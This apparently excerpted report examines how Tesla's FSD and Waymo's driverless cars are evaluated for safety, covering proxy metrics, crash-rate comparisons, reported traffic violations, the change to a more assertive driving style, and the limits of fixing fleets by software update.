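Tesla's European tests covered too few miles to compare crash rates, so Tesla also measured honking, indicator use, hard acceleration and braking, automatic emergency braking and hard cornering. Reuters asked seven traffic-safety researchers to examine this work, and Claims Journal published the results. The researchers considered honking and indicator use poor signs of crash danger. They thought hard braking could be more useful, but said its relationship to crash rates was not well established. They also criticised Tesla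 for comparing its own professional drivers using FSD with ordinary owners driving manually. All seven said the study provides no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

These measures can also miss aggressive driving. None of them records the gap to the car ahead during steady driving, so a policy that tailgates smoothly would score well. A sudden cut-in that makes the car behind brake might also leave no trace in the Tesla's own data. Tesla reports that cars using FSD in North America have 99% fewer minor collisions during highway lane changes than cars driven by hand with active safety features. This figure does not measure how much room the cars leave.

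The American comparisons that Tesla sent to some European regulators had a more basic fault. According to TVN24's *Tesla pod lupą w Europie*, Reuters found that Tesla had compared airbag-deploying crashes in its own cars with a national rate that included much less serious crashes. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla and has fewer safety systems. Tesla's later analysis for regulators avoids part of this problem by comparing Teslas with Teslas, but its results still depend heavily on the comparison group. On non-highway roads, FSD had 40–69% fewer major collisions than Teslas driven by hand with active safety features, and 71–90% fewer than those without them.

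In Tesla's road tests on fixed routes, safety drivers had to intervene at 2 of 829 highway entries and 51 of 861 exits. In one set of daytime tests, they had to intervene at 26 of 113 exits. Tesla classed none of these failures as critical to safety. Drivers could intervene to avoid danger or to prevent a traffic violation, so the totals do not show whether the car was too aggressive, too timid or in the wrong lane. A rude merge could also count as a pass, because a pass means only that the driver saw no need to intervene.

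### Waymo's "confidently assertive" cars

In 2025, Waymo said that it was making its cars "confidently assertive". Its earlier, more passive cars had disrupted traffic, and the company thought it needed a firmer driving style to run more cars in busy cities. The general change in style was therefore deliberate, but Waymo has not disclosed how it changed the policy or whether the change introduced unintended behaviour.

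Several violations were reported that year. In September, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a fine because it had no driver. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo cars passed school buses that had stopped with their warning signals on. Waymo would not have wanted this, but the assertive style may have made such violations more likely by making the cars less likely to wait. The cars may equally have misjudged the scene. Distinguishing between these explanations would require running the old and new policies through the same situations.

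Crash data show no sign that Waymo's cars have become more dangerous overall, although the best independent study ends too early to test this. That study, by IIHS, compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with human driving in the same four areas. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles of the kind people would normally report to the police, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Their overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

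Waymo's own figures cover 271.3 million miles (about 436 million km) to June 2026. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* gives 0.42 injury crashes per million km, 82% below the estimated 2.34 for human drivers in the same areas. Roughly four-fifths of the distance was driven in 2025 or later, so a large rise in injuries after the change of style should be visible in the total, but expansion to other cities or other software improvements could hide a small one.

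The human rate is partly an estimate, because Waymo adjusts it for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 1.6 per million km and the reduction about 74%, so the correction does not account for most of the difference. The crash counts include collisions regardless of fault, which is useful for judging assertive driving because a car that cuts in may be hit from behind by another driver. However, the counts omit cases in which the other driver brakes in time to avoid a collision.

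Highway driving is the largest gap in this evidence. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in several areas in November 2025, but its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. The 82% figure therefore does not measure how its cars merge, follow or change lanes at freeway speed. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues more broadly in Infobae's report that aggregate safety figures can understate unusual failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. An overly assertive or overly timid driving style would probably show up first in such events.

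### Correcting a whole fleet by software update

Both companies can change how thousands of cars drive by sending them new software. Engineers typically reproduce the fault from recorded drives, change a setting or retrain the network, and test the new version in simulation and on a few cars before releasing it to the rest. If the fault is a safety defect, American law treats the update as a recall, even though no car has to be taken to a workshop.

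Such an update works best on behaviour that the company deliberately programmed. When Tesla removed rolling stops, it could disable one function and check that cars now stopped at the sign. It could likewise limit "Speed Offset" to 10%. Learned behaviour is harder to remove because retraining can cause new failures elsewhere, as it did in Guan and Li's city-driving experiment. Releasing the retrained policy to a fleet would spread those failures as quickly as the fix.

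An update can also fail to address the cause of a problem. After a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian in poor visibility, the company changed how the system detects that its cameras cannot see properly. Further analysis found that the change would have affected only three of the nine crashes under investigation, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. Waymo had already updated its cars when it issued a recall over school buses in December 2025, but the Austin school district reported further violations after the update.

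Each new version also makes earlier evidence less relevant. A total of 24 million km may combine several versions, and a change that shortens following gaps could reach every car within days, long before crash counts show the effect. RDW has, for now, increased Tesla's reporting from yearly to monthly. Monthly reports could reveal such a change early if they include speeds, headways and hard braking by following cars as well as collisions.
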